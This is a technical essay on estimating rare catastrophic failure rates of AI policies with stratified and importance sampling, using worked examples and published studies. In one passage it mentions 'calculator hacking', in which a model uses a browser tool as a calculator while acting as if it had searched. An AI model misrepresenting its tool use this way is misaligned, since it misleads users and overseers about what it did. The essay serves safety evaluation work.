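# Stratified and importance sampling for rare failures in policy evaluation, and when the estimates are upper bounds

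## What is being estimated, and why ordinary test runs miss it

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics and simulation that deals with probabilities too small to measure by simple counting. Engineers use it to estimate the chance that a building fails in an earthquake or an aircraft in turbulence. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, call an event rare if its probability is below about one in a thousand. Researchers have since applied the same methods to learned decision-makers such as driving controllers, walking robots and language models. Someone who wants to release such a system needs to know how often it will fail catastrophically in use, and the answer may be once in a million runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, point out that rare but severe failures can matter in practice at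 deployment scale. For example, a chatbot that answers a hundred million queries a day and fails on one in a million will fail about a hundred times a day.

### The quantity

A *policy* is the decision-making system under test, such as a driving controller, a language model or an agent that uses tools. A *scenario* is everything outside the policy that a test run fixes or draws at random, including the environment, users, prompts and faults. Each run puts the policy into one scenario and records the outcome. The *failure event*, written F, is the precisely defined outcome whose probability the evaluator wants to estimate.

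For example, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested policies on two simulated tasks from DeepMind. In one, the policy had to keep a humanoid body standing. The scenario was the body's starting pose, and the failure event was the head dropping below a fixed height. In the other, a driving task, the scenario was the shape of the track, and the failure event was any collision with a wall.

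Two probability distributions matter throughout. The *base distribution* P is the distribution of scenarios, and of the policy's own random choices, for which the evaluator has to report the failure rate. The *proposal distribution* Q is the one from which the evaluator actually draws the test runs. In ordinary testing they are the same. The target is

p = P(F) = E_P[1_F],

where 1_F equals 1 on a run that fails and 0 on any other run, and E_P is the average under the base distribution. (A bare p is always the failure rate; p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities, or densities, that P and Q give to a particular run x.) Writing the rate as an average looks like pedantry, but it is what allows an evaluator to estimate it from samples, and later to estimate it from samples drawn under Q.

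### Why counting fails

The obvious method is plain Monte Carlo, which draws n independent runs from P and reports the share that fail. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true rate on average over repeated evaluations. Beck and Zuev also stress the advantage that its accuracy depends only on p and n, not on how many variables describe a scenario or how irregular the set of failing scenarios is.

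Ordinary testing takes many runs to find a rare failure. If each run fails with probability p, the first failure takes 1/p runs on average. The chance that n runs contain no failure is (1−p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), so an evaluator who makes 1/p runs still has a 37% chance of seeing none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 3/p runs.

One failure is also a poor basis for a rate. The share of failures has variance p(1−p)/n, and dividing its standard deviation by p gives the relative standard error:

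√((1−p)/(np)).

For small p, the relative error is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Accuracy therefore depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of safe runs. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 100 failures, which requires about 10⁸ runs when p = 10⁻⁶.

| True failure rate p | Average wait for one failure | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one | Runs for 10% relative error |
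|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 300 million | 10 billion |

*Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) explains why error should be measured relative to p. When p is tiny, the plain estimate will more likely than not be 0. In absolute terms, 0 is extremely close to one in a million, but it does not distinguish a true rate of one in a million from one in a billion, and a decision about release may depend on that difference.

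*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ for a baseline controller of Go2, a four-legged robot. Even at this rate, which is not very rare, a tester needs on average about 2,800 simulated runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred. The median humanoid policy that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than the policy's entire training, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies by plain testing, but 36 never failed during the evaluation. The tests gave no grounds for choosing among those 36, although their true failure rates differed.

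Uesato and colleagues also describe a car maker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. They say the maker would need to test the car for at least 100 million miles. Based on the third column of the table, the distance seems to be closer to 300 million miles if the maker wants 95% confidence and the car never crashes during testing.

Language models present the same difficulty. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model gives the outputs of interest a small enough probability, an empirical estimate will almost certainly be zero. OpenAI has run into this limit even with a large supply of realistic test cases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replay the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, let an unreleased model write the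 next reply, and count the misbehaviour. They warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among 1 million simulated ones. By the formula above, the chance of missing it is about 90%. OpenAI's post on the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says the company does not expect to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

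### Two remedies

*Stratified sampling* divides the scenarios into cells, called strata, whose shares under the base distribution the evaluator knows. The evaluator decides how many runs each stratum gets, estimates a failure rate in each, multiplies each rate by the stratum's share and adds up the results. Suppose 1% of a car's trips take place in fog, and the controller fails on one foggy trip in 10,000 and never in clear weather. The overall failure rate is then 10⁻⁶. Seeing a hundred failures takes 100 million trips drawn from the ordinary mix, but only a million foggy ones. The evaluator then multiplies the foggy failure rate by 0.01 to get the overall rate. In practice, the evaluator does not know beforehand that the controller never fails in clear weather, and has to use some of the runs to check.

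*Importance sampling* changes how likely each scenario is and then corrects for the change. The evaluator draws runs from a proposal Q that makes hazards more common, and gives each run x the likelihood-ratio weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), its probability under the base distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimate is the mean of the weight times the failure indicator:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) 1_F(xᵢ).

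In the foggy-car example, if Q makes half of all trips foggy, every foggy trip has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. About one run in 20,000 fails, and each failure counts for 0.02, so the weighted estimate averages 10⁻⁶. Without the weights, the evaluator would report one in 20,000, which is fifty times the true rate. We call this unweighted failure rate the *unweighted stress estimate*. The weighted estimate is unbiased if Q can produce every failing run that P can produce and the evaluator computes the weights correctly. Even then, Beck and Zuev caution that a badly chosen proposal, under which no failures turn up or the weights vary widely, yields a very poor estimate.

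### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

Searching for failures is easy to confuse with estimating their probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks. *Falsification* looks for any disturbance that makes the system break its specification. *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failing disturbance with the highest probability under a model of the environment. *Failure probability estimation* computes the average of the failure indicator under that model, which is the p defined above. Falsification needs no probability model, so a tester can succeed at it without knowing whether the failure is common or rare.

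Finding a failure and measuring the failure rate also call for different designs. Uesato and colleagues show that if the tester already knows how dangerous each scenario is, the quickest way to find a failure is to run the most dangerous one repeatedly until the policy fails. That design is useless for measurement because it leaves out every other scenario that contributes to the rate. Practical search methods have a milder form of the same defect. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification tends to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leaves the rest of the space unexplored.

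Uesato and colleagues compared how many episodes it takes to find a failure with how many it takes to estimate the failure rate. They trained a network to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, using failures from earlier and weaker versions of the same policy. With the network, the median search for a humanoid failure took 33 episodes, against 110,000 for random testing. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 15,000 episodes with the network and 510,000 without it. Even with the network, estimating the rate took several hundred times as many episodes as finding a failure.

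*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that an evaluator who estimates the failure probability well also collects a distribution of failures, which provides a counterexample and the most likely failure with almost no extra work. A set of counterexamples does not yield a failure probability in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that failure-seeking tests are poor predictors of how real failure rates change. OpenAI's system cards report results on "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. Williams and colleagues tested whether changes in those results predict changes in misbehaviour after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the Challenging Prompts results moved in the same direction as the real frequency 54% of the time.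 Results from replaying a representative sample of traffic did so 92% of the time on the same categories.

The gap in that comparison is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison covers few categories, and the same team designed the winning method. When they predicted actual rates for GPT-5.4, representative replay beat the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but on the whole it did not beat the naive guess that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst miss was a factor of 21, on calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one, so drawing from the right scenarios does not help much if the runs themselves are unrealistic.

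### A recommendation and its untested half

In the January 2026 preprint *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey builds both remedies into MAP-AI (Monte Carlo Alignment for Policy), a general procedure for approving AI policies. MAP-AI simulates a policy many times under a "scenario generator", which serves as the base distribution. It admits the policy only if the estimated probability of breaking a constraint and a measure of the losses in the worst cases both stay under limits the institution has chosen.

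In Section 4.4 of the preprint, Duffey encourages evaluators to over-sample hazardous regions to discover failures. But they must compute every reported metric under a "declared evaluation distribution", which can be either the base scenario generator or a stress distribution they have specified. This is meant to keep evaluators from conflating "failures were found" with "failures are likely".

In Section 5.3, Duffey recommends allocating runs across strata, such as operating regimes, so that the test covers each relevant condition and the evaluator can report risk for each regime. He also recommends importance sampling, with a proposal that draws known hazards more often than they really occur. The evaluator can then build an unbiased estimate if the likelihood ratios are available; otherwise, according to the preprint, the "resulting estimates are treated as conservative upper bounds".

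Most of this is sound and standard, except the final clause, which section 5.3 gives without a derivation or any condition on the proposal. The unweighted share estimates Q(F), the failure rate under the proposal, which is at least p only if the proposal gives failures at least as much probability as the base distribution does. The regions that experts know to be hazardous need not be the regions where this particular policy fails, so an evaluator who looks for hazards may not see more failures than ordinary use would produce, though intuitively they should. The wording also leaves unclear whether the bound is meant to hold on average or in any single evaluation.

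Failures in Duffey's own worked example are common enough to estimate by counting them in plain runs, without a proposal distribution, so the example does not test the rule. The system starts in a normal regime and, at each of 20 steps, has a 2% chance of falling permanently into an adverse one. A run fails if its total utility ends at −40 or lower. The cautious policy fails only if the adverse regime arrives at the first step, which has probability 0.02. The aggressive policy fails if it arrives within the first four steps, which has probability 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 0.0776. Duffey's simulation of 200,000 plain runs per policy gave estimates of 0.0204 and 0.0782.

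An evaluator without weights is safer following the preprint's other rule. The unweighted share is a valid estimate of the failure rate under Q, and the evaluator can report it as such as long as the report describes Q.

### What to write down before the first run

The quantity p has meaning only relative to a *base distribution*. For a deployed product, the natural choice is real traffic, but the evaluator has to specify which traffic and which dates. Williams and colleagues excluded enterprise accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among other things, so they describe their rates as most representative of the remaining traffic. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, although system prompt changes along the way complicate that comparison. For a robot, the base distribution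 may be only a finite pool of candidate scenarios, which need not match the full physical deployment. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* states this caveat about its own estimates.

The evaluator should also record which parts are random. Uesato and colleagues distinguish the starting condition, which the tester can choose, from the remaining randomness in the agent and the environment, which the tester can neither choose nor observe. Because of this remaining randomness, each scenario has its own failure probability between 0 and 1, and p is the average of those probabilities over the base distribution. If a product samples a language model's words at random, an evaluator who makes the model always output its most likely next word has measured a different policy. Duffey likewise says that every result must state which components the evaluator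 randomised and which stayed fixed. The evaluator also needs this record for weighting, because the weights have to account for every distribution that the evaluator altered.

The *failure event* needs a definition that a program or a grader can apply without discretion. One example in the survey by Corso and colleagues is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are simultaneously less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. Few language model failures can be defined that precisely, so Williams and colleagues freeze a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour before making their predictions, and note that their rates describe the grader's output. Grading errors matter more when failures are rare. If a grader wrongly flags one safe run in 100,000 and the true failure rate is one in a million, ten out of every eleven flagged runs are false alarms,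 and the estimated rate is eleven times the true rate.

The last thing to specify is the *unit*, such as per run, per query, per conversation, per mile or per day. OpenAI's floor of 1 in 200,000 is per message, while its example of a failure too rare to catch is per conversation, so comparing them requires knowing how many messages a conversation contains. Converting a rate to a different unit also requires knowing whether failures cluster. A rate of one in a million per query, at a million queries a day, means one failure a day on average. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. If one bad software update or popular malicious prompt can cause hundreds of failures together, the daily average is still one, but most days have no failures and a few have many.

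## Dividing scenarios into regimes and allocating runs among them

After fixing the base distribution, the failure event and the unit, the evaluator decides how to divide the scenarios into strata and how many runs to give each one.

### The estimator and its variance

Every scenario has to belong to exactly one stratum. A stratum is often an operating regime, such as normal operation, operation with a broken sensor or operation under attack, but any feature that the evaluator can determine before the run will do. If stratum h has share W_h under the base distribution, and f_h of its n_h runs fail, the stratified estimate is

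p̂ = Σ W_h × (f_h / n_h).

Each scenario's share has to come from outside the test. For a deployed product, the evaluator can classify logged traffic and count how much falls into each scenario. For accidents that have hardly ever happened, engineers calculate the shares from the reliability of components. Nakayama (2015), in *Estimating a Failure Probability Using a Combination of Variance-Reduction Techniques*, simulates a blackout at a nuclear power station. Three intermediate events, such as whether a safety relief valve sticks open, lead to four scenarios, and each scenario's share is the product of the known probabilities along its branch. One scenario has a share of 0.99938 × 0.0019, or about 0.19%. Nakayama still gives every scenario a quarter of the runs, then weights the results by the shares to correct the proportions in the estimate.

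The estimate is unbiased because f_h/n_h equals the stratum's true failure rate p_h on average, and Σ W_h p_h is the overall rate p. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a fixed pool of test questions, with any partition and any allocation that gives each stratum at least one run. A poor choice of strata therefore reduces precision but does not bias the estimate.

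This requires that the shares be correct and that the scenarios within each stratum appear in the same proportions as under the base distribution. The second condition is easy to violate. If an evaluator fills the adversarial stratum with the cleverest attacks a red team has found, the measured failure rate is the rate on those attacks, and multiplying it by the share of all adversarial traffic probably gives an overestimate.

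If the runs are independent, the variance is

Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² σ_h² / n_h, where σ_h² = p_h(1 − p_h).

Each stratum adds its own term, and the evaluator can shrink a term only by making more runs in that stratum.

### Proportional and Neyman allocation

*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum its share of the n runs, n_h = nW_h. The variance is then Σ W_h σ_h² / n, which is lower than that of plain sampling by

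Σ W_h (p_h − p)² / n.

Proportional allocation is therefore never worse than plain sampling, apart from rounding, but for rare failures it is hardly better. The fraction of the variance it removes is approximately Σ W_h p_h² / p, which is the average of the stratum failure rates, weighted by each stratum's share of the failures. If most failures occur in a stratum where the policy fails one time in twenty, proportional allocation removes about 5% of the variance, and if the policy fails there only one time in a thousand, the reduction is about 0.1%.

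*Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, minimises the variance for a given number of runs. One more run in stratum h lowers the variance by

W_h² σ_h² / (n_h(n_h + 1)).

An evaluator who always puts the next run where this gain is largest ends up with the best possible allocation, as Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) show in *TS-Neyman*. When there are many runs, the gains even out across strata, which happens when W_h σ_h / n_h is the same in all of them. Hence

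n_h = n × W_h σ_h / Σ W_j σ_j,

and the variance becomes (Σ W_h σ_h)² / n.

When failures are rare, the standard deviation of outcomes in regime h, σ_h, is close to √p_h, where p_h is the regime's failure probability. A regime that fails a hundred times as often as another of the same size should therefore get only ten times as many runs. Allocating runs in proportion to failure probability would give it too many.

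If a run in stratum h costs c_h, the evaluator should compare gains per unit of cost, and the rule becomes n_h proportional to W_h σ_h / √c_h. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, gives the same rule as a limiting case. Its strata can be defined by, for example, the step at which a safety gate first blocks the agent. Because of the square root, if adversarial runs need a human attacker and cost a hundred times as much as other runs, their number relative to the other strata should fall only to a tenth of what it would be at equal cost.

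### Three regimes

Suppose a policy works under ordinary, degraded and adversarial conditions, with these shares and failure rates:

| Regime | Share W_h | Failure rate p_h | Contribution W_h p_h | W_h σ_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.989 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00313 |
| Degraded | 0.010 | 10⁻³ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00032 |
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻² | 5.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00022 |

The overall failure rate is about 7.0 × 10⁻⁵. The adversarial regime accounts for 72% of it, although only one scenario in a thousand is adversarial. The last column gives the Neyman allocation, which assigns about 85% of the runs to the ordinary regime, 9% to the degraded and 6% to the adversarial.

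| Allocation | Variance reduction against plain sampling | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1 | 1.43 million |
| Proportional | 1.04 times | 1.38 million |
| Equal | 2.3 times | 610,000 |
| Neyman | 5.2 times | 270,000 |

Equal allocation does fairly well here, and the evaluator can use it without knowing the failure rates. But the final estimate must weight each regime's failure rate by that regime's share of scenarios. The unweighted failure rate across all runs would be 1.7%, over 200 times the true rate.

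The ordinary regime is the safest, and it gets 85% of the runs because its failures are so rare. The 270,000 runs should produce about 820 adversarial failures, 24 degraded ones and 2 ordinary ones. With 2 expected failures, the ordinary failure rate is uncertain by about 65%. That regime contributes 14% of the overall rate, so its uncertainty alone is 9% of the total, nearly all the error the evaluator has allowed.

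Strata help only to the extent that they isolate the failures. In this example they isolate the adversarial and degraded failures, but failures within the large ordinary stratum are as rare as before. Even if the evaluator knew the exact failure rates of the two hazardous regimes and could assign every run to the ordinary one, the variance would be only about 7 times lower than with plain sampling. Suppose instead that all the ordinary failures occur in an identifiable 1% of ordinary scenarios, such as those with a low sun behind the car ahead. With that 1% as a fourth stratum, Neyman allocation would cut the variance almost a hundredfold. It would also assign no runs to the other 99% of ordinary scenarios, so the whole gain depends on the evaluator being right that nothing fails there.

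### Evidence from stratified evaluation of AI models

In published tests on AI models, the gains from allocation are modest. Liu, Liu and colleagues wanted to estimate a language model's accuracy on a benchmark while paying experts to mark only a few answers. They had a smaller, cheaper model answer each question ten times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They sorted the questions into five strata by this measure and used agreement among the smaller model's answers as a proxy for the unknown σ_h. Their main comparison of allocation rules used 3,000 questions from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned set of academic questions, and repeated the sampling 3,000 times at each of five budgets between 50 and 800 marked answers.

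Equal allocation had 90.9% of the mean squared error of uniform sampling, proportional allocation had 91.4%, the approximate Neyman rule had 83.7%, and allocation using the true standard deviations had 82.8%. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer marked answers than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. Two strata did not separate easy questions from hard ones well enough, and eight left too few marked answers in each stratum.

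Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, are more sceptical of unequal allocation. They replayed human judgments from three collections of preference data and 19 question-answering systems, with strata formed from automatic judges' scores. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata. Unequal allocation gave larger gains in some collections, but it assigned too few labels to strata where the automatic judge was confident and the human verdicts varied. This raised the error there.

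That advice suits the outcomes they studied, which are common. Model errors and human preferences have visibly different averages across strata, so proportional allocation already removes a useful part of the variance. For failures at a rate of 10⁻⁵, it removes almost none, as the example shows, so the evaluator has to allocate unequally to gain much. Their warning about confident scores applies even more strongly here, because an unequal allocation can do the most damage in a regime that everyone believes to be safe.

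### Pilot runs and minimum numbers

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation σ_h of each stratum, which depends on the failure rate the evaluator is trying to estimate. Evaluators usually handle this by making a few pilot runs in every stratum, estimating each σ_h from them, and allocating the remaining runs accordingly.

When failures are rare, using a pilot to allocate runs can bias the estimate. Suppose the evaluator makes 1,000 pilot runs in each of the three regimes above. The adversarial regime produces about 50 failures. The degraded regime has a 37% chance of producing none, and the ordinary regime a 99% chance. A regime with no pilot failures has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so the formula gives it no further runs. If the evaluator then pools the pilot with the later runs, the final estimate is about a fifth too low on average, because a regime with no pilot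 failures keeps its estimate of zero, while a regime that happened to show one gets many more runs, which pull its estimate back down towards the truth.

Liu, Zou and colleagues warn of this bias from pooling. In their experiments on the 19 question-answering systems, ordinary 95% intervals from pooled labels contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Leaving the pilot out of the final estimate removes the bias as long as every stratum gets some fresh runs. If a large stratum gets only a few, though, the estimate is still unbiased but too noisy to be useful.

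Morikawa and colleagues measured how much sparse pilots increase estimation error. One of their simulations had five strata with error rates from 2% to 35%, and budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels. A two-stage design that based its allocation directly on the pilot had 4 to 38 times the mean squared error of an allocation based on the true standard deviations. A rule that kept updating its estimates and always chose the stratum with the largest apparent gain was even worse, with up to 79 times the error of that same baseline. Equal allocation had at most 1.5 times the baseline error.

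They also replayed a real case in which a classifier labels online comments and the strata are five levels of the classifier's confidence. With 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation assigned 703 to the least confident group, while the rule that selected the largest apparent gain assigned 1,506.

Their own algorithm, TS-Neyman, draws a plausible variance for each stratum at random and puts the next run where the resulting gain is largest. The distribution it draws from is wide when a stratum has had few runs, so such a stratum can still get more runs even if its first ones showed no failures. The algorithm stayed within about 15% of the ideal in the simulation and within 8% on the comments. But the error rates in both were thousands of times higher than the ordinary rate in the example above. In a stratum that has shown no failures, the drawn variances depend entirely on the evaluator's starting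 assumption and the number of runs, so for very rare failures that assumption would largely determine the allocation.

A simpler safeguard is a minimum number of runs per stratum. *Say One Thing, Do Another* (2025), a study of AI agents that operate mobile phones, gives every stratum a fixed minimum and divides the remaining runs in proportion to stratum size. Liu, Liu and colleagues require at least one label per stratum and add a constant to every estimated standard deviation, so that no stratum's allocation falls to near zero. *FailureScope* (2026), which looks for weaknesses of language models in clusters of similar tasks, treats three tests per cluster as the minimum for a reliable failure rate.

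Three tests can reveal a common weakness, but they will rarely reveal a failure rate of one in a thousand. A better minimum depends on the smallest contribution to the overall failure rate that the evaluator wants to detect. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in a stratum that contributes t to the overall rate, the evaluator needs about 3W_h/t runs there. For t = 10⁻⁵ in the three-regime example, that means about 297,000 ordinary runs, 3,000 degraded and 300 adversarial. The total is about 300,000, the same as plain sampling would need. Stratification reduces the number of runs needed to measure failures that the evaluator has already located, but not the number needed to check a large stratum that seems safe.

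### Reporting by regime

Duffey recommends strata partly so that the evaluator can report risk for each regime, but the allocation that is best for estimating the overall rate may give poor estimates for individual regimes. Under Neyman allocation with 270,000 runs, the relative error is about 3% for the adversarial failure rate, 21% for the degraded rate and 65% for the ordinary rate. If the decision depends on a separate limit for degraded operation, the evaluator needs more degraded runs than the formula gives. Morikawa and colleagues point out that optimising a single average can leave few runs for groups that matter for safety or fairness. They recommend setting minimum quotas, choosing subgroup measures in advance, and publishing the number of runs in each stratum.

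If an evaluator also wants a summary figure that counts every regime equally, the allocation should follow those equal weights rather than the regimes' shares. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, 2026) derives the equivalent result for choosing training examples. When a rare class with share π has the same total weight as the common class, and outcomes vary equally in both, equal allocation gives a lower variance than proportional allocation by a factor of 1/(4π(1 − π)), which is about 25 for a class with a 1% share.

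Failure rates by regime are also useful when the regimes' shares are unknown. The share of adversarial use depends on who decides to attack and how often, and a history of few attacks is weak evidence about either. If the report gives the three failure rates separately, a reader who disagrees with the evaluator's 0.1% can substitute another share and recompute the overall rate.

### Strata combined with importance sampling

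Stratification alone doesn't make rare failures more common within a large stratum, so it makes sense to combine it with a proposal distribution that does. *Importance Sampling and Stratification for Value-at-Risk*, by Glasserman, Heidelberger and Shahabuddin, is a clear example from finance. It estimates the probability that a portfolio of options loses more than a given amount within ten days. Calculating the portfolio's value in each simulated market takes a lot of computation, but a quadratic formula can approximate the loss quickly. The paper uses this approximation to choose a proposal under which large losses are common and to sort the simulated markets into 40 strata by approximate loss.

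One of their portfolios consists of options on ten assets, with correlations taken from ten international stock indices, and its probability of a large loss is 1.1%. With 120,000 runs, the methods reduced the variance against plain sampling as follows:

| Method | Variance reduction |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling alone | 18 times |
| Strata with allocation estimated from a pilot, no importance sampling | 70 times |
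| Importance sampling and strata, equal allocation | 119 times |
| Importance sampling and strata, allocation estimated from a pilot | 1,397 times |

The pilot took 100 runs in each stratum, or 4,000 in all, and multiplied the gain of the combined method by about 12.

Changing the distribution before dividing it into strata puts large losses in more of the strata. Glasserman and colleagues first replaced the base distribution with a proposal, then divided the proposal into equally likely strata, about half of which contained large losses. If they had divided the base distribution into 40 equally likely strata, only a few would have contained any. With this order, each stratum's share in the formula is its probability under the proposal, and each run is also weighted by its likelihood ratio.

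This case is unusually favourable because the approximation comes from the same mathematics as the portfolio's value, and pilot runs can provide some information about an event with a probability of 1.1%. Few evaluators can approximate so well when a driving controller will crash. In the same experiments, a worse approximation increased the variance. One portfolio lost money whether prices rose or fell, but a cruder, linear approximation shifted the proposal towards price rises, so losses from falling prices became rarer than under plain sampling. At a loss probability of 1.3%, importance sampling alone had 2.5 times the variance of plain sampling, and adding strata reduced this only to about 1.7 times. Glasserman and colleagues note that such an estimate can appear too low in small samples, because the neglected losses seldom occur. In their later paper, *Variance Reduction Techniques for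 Estimating Value-at-Risk*, combining importance sampling with stratification based on the quadratic approximation usually reduced the variance at least tenfold and often more than a hundredfold, with no improvement in one extreme case.

The gains for AI models are smaller and more mixed. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested the combination of strata and importance sampling on six classifiers with error rates from 0.44% to 19%. They used proportional allocation because estimating the variance of each stratum would take many labels. On MNIST handwritten digits, where the classifier erred on 1% of images, strata alone brought no gain, while the combination was about 9 times as efficient as random sampling with 100 labels. On a breast cancer data set with 50 labels, importance sampling with a poor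 proposal was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling, and adding strata raised this to 1.65. But on a smaller set of digits, importance sampling alone was 3.4 times as efficient as random sampling, and the combination only 2.2 times. Strata seem to offer some protection against a mediocre proposal, but they can also require runs in regions that a good proposal would have avoided.

### When the strata or their shares are wrong

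Errors in the regimes' assumed shares of traffic bias the estimate, and more runs don't reduce that bias. If the evaluator uses shares V_h and the true ones are W_h, the bias is Σ (V_h − W_h) p_h. In the three-regime example, suppose the evaluator assumes that adversarial scenarios make up 0.1% of traffic, but the true share is 0.2%. The true failure rate is then 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, over 70% higher than the evaluator reports. The evaluator can't detect this error from the test runs, because the failure rates within the regimes are all correct.

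The error shows up only when someone counts the scenarios in each regime in a fresh sample from the base distribution. This takes much less effort than testing because it requires only classifying scenarios, not waiting for failures. A sample of 100,000 scenarios contains about 100 adversarial ones, enough to estimate their share to within about 10%. But the classification has to be very accurate, because mislabeling one ordinary scenario in a thousand as adversarial doubles the apparent adversarial share.

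A starved stratum appears in the results table as a large share with few runs and no failures. It also makes the standard error misleading, because evaluators usually estimate the variance from the observed failure rates, and a stratum with no failures then adds nothing. Even the ideal allocation of 270,000 runs yields no ordinary failure in about one evaluation in ten. The evaluator would then typically report a rate of about 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative standard error of 4%, although the true rate is more than three standard errors higher. Nakayama found a related shortfall for a much more common failure, with a rate of 4.65%. With 400 runs, upper limits meant to hold 95% of the time held only 87% of the time.

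Strata can also miss a regime. Suppose that one scenario in 5,000 involves a failed software update, that the policy fails in half of these, and that nobody has listed the condition. It adds 10⁻⁴ to the overall failure rate, more than the three known regimes together. If the evaluator builds the ordinary stratum from a simulator that never produces a failed update, no number of runs will reveal the problem. The evaluator can look for such gaps by classifying real traffic with a "none of these" category and checking how much ends up there, and by drawing some runs directly from recorded traffic without sorting them first. Failures that cluster on an unexpected feature, or incidents in use that fit none of the strata, are also signs of a missing regime.

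Shares that were right at release may change later. If a popular jailbreak raises adversarial use from 0.1% to 0.5% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises from 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ with no change in the policy. The evaluator can detect this by keeping a running count of traffic in each regime, and can correct for it by putting the new shares into the old formula, without new tests. A change within a regime is harder to notice. If attackers find a better method but attack as often as before, the adversarial failure rate rises while the shares stay the same, and only new runs or reports of actual failures will show it.

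## Choosing a sampling distribution that over-weights hazards

Importance sampling can make failures more common in the sample even where strata cannot isolate them, but its precision depends heavily on the proposal distribution. Evaluators usually write down the ideal proposal, then look for a similar one they can sample from.

### The ideal proposal

In the formulas below, μ is the true failure rate, to keep it apart from the density p(x). The ideal proposal is the base distribution restricted to failures:

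q*(x) = p(x) 1_F(x) / μ.

Every run from q* fails, and the failures keep the proportions they have in ordinary use. If crashes in fog are three times as likely as crashes in snow in ordinary use, they are also three times as likely under q*. Each run has the weight p(x)/q*(x) = μ, which is the failure rate, so a single run would give the exact answer.

The definition of q* contains the failure probability μ that the evaluator is trying to estimate, as *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) points out. To compute q*, the evaluator would also need to know which scenarios fail. The evaluator can sample from q* without knowing either, by drawing runs from the base distribution and keeping the ones that fail, but this takes 1/μ runs per failure on average, which is no better than plain Monte Carlo.

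The formula changes slightly if the same scenario only sometimes leads to failure. Let f(x) be the probability that the policy fails in scenario x. Uesato and colleagues show that the minimum-variance proposal is then proportional to p(x)√f(x). The square root appears for the same reason as in Neyman allocation. Even this proposal leaves some variance, because the evaluator can choose the scenario but not the outcome. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies importance sampling to tests of language models, gives the minimum-variance proposal without the square root, which is correct only if the scenario fully determines the outcome.

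The ideal proposal also depends on one exact definition of failure. Liu and colleagues, in their work on weighted ensemble sampling, consider an evaluator who later widens that definition. The old ideal proposal gives the newly included failures zero probability, so reweighting the old runs cannot recover the new rate, and the evaluator has to draw new runs from a proposal that covers them. For example, if a regulator extends "near collision" from 500 feet to 600, a proposal that produces only encounters closer than 500 feet will never sample those between 500 and 600.

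### Two sources of variance

Since q* is out of reach, the evaluator needs to know how much a cruder proposal costs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the weighted estimate into two parts:

Var(p̂) = (μ²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here n is the number of runs, r is the failure rate under the proposal, and χ² measures the mismatch within the failure region. It is the average of (q*(x)/q_F(x) − 1)² over failing runs from the proposal, where q_F is the proposal restricted to failures. It is zero if the proposal produces the different kinds of failure in their true proportions.

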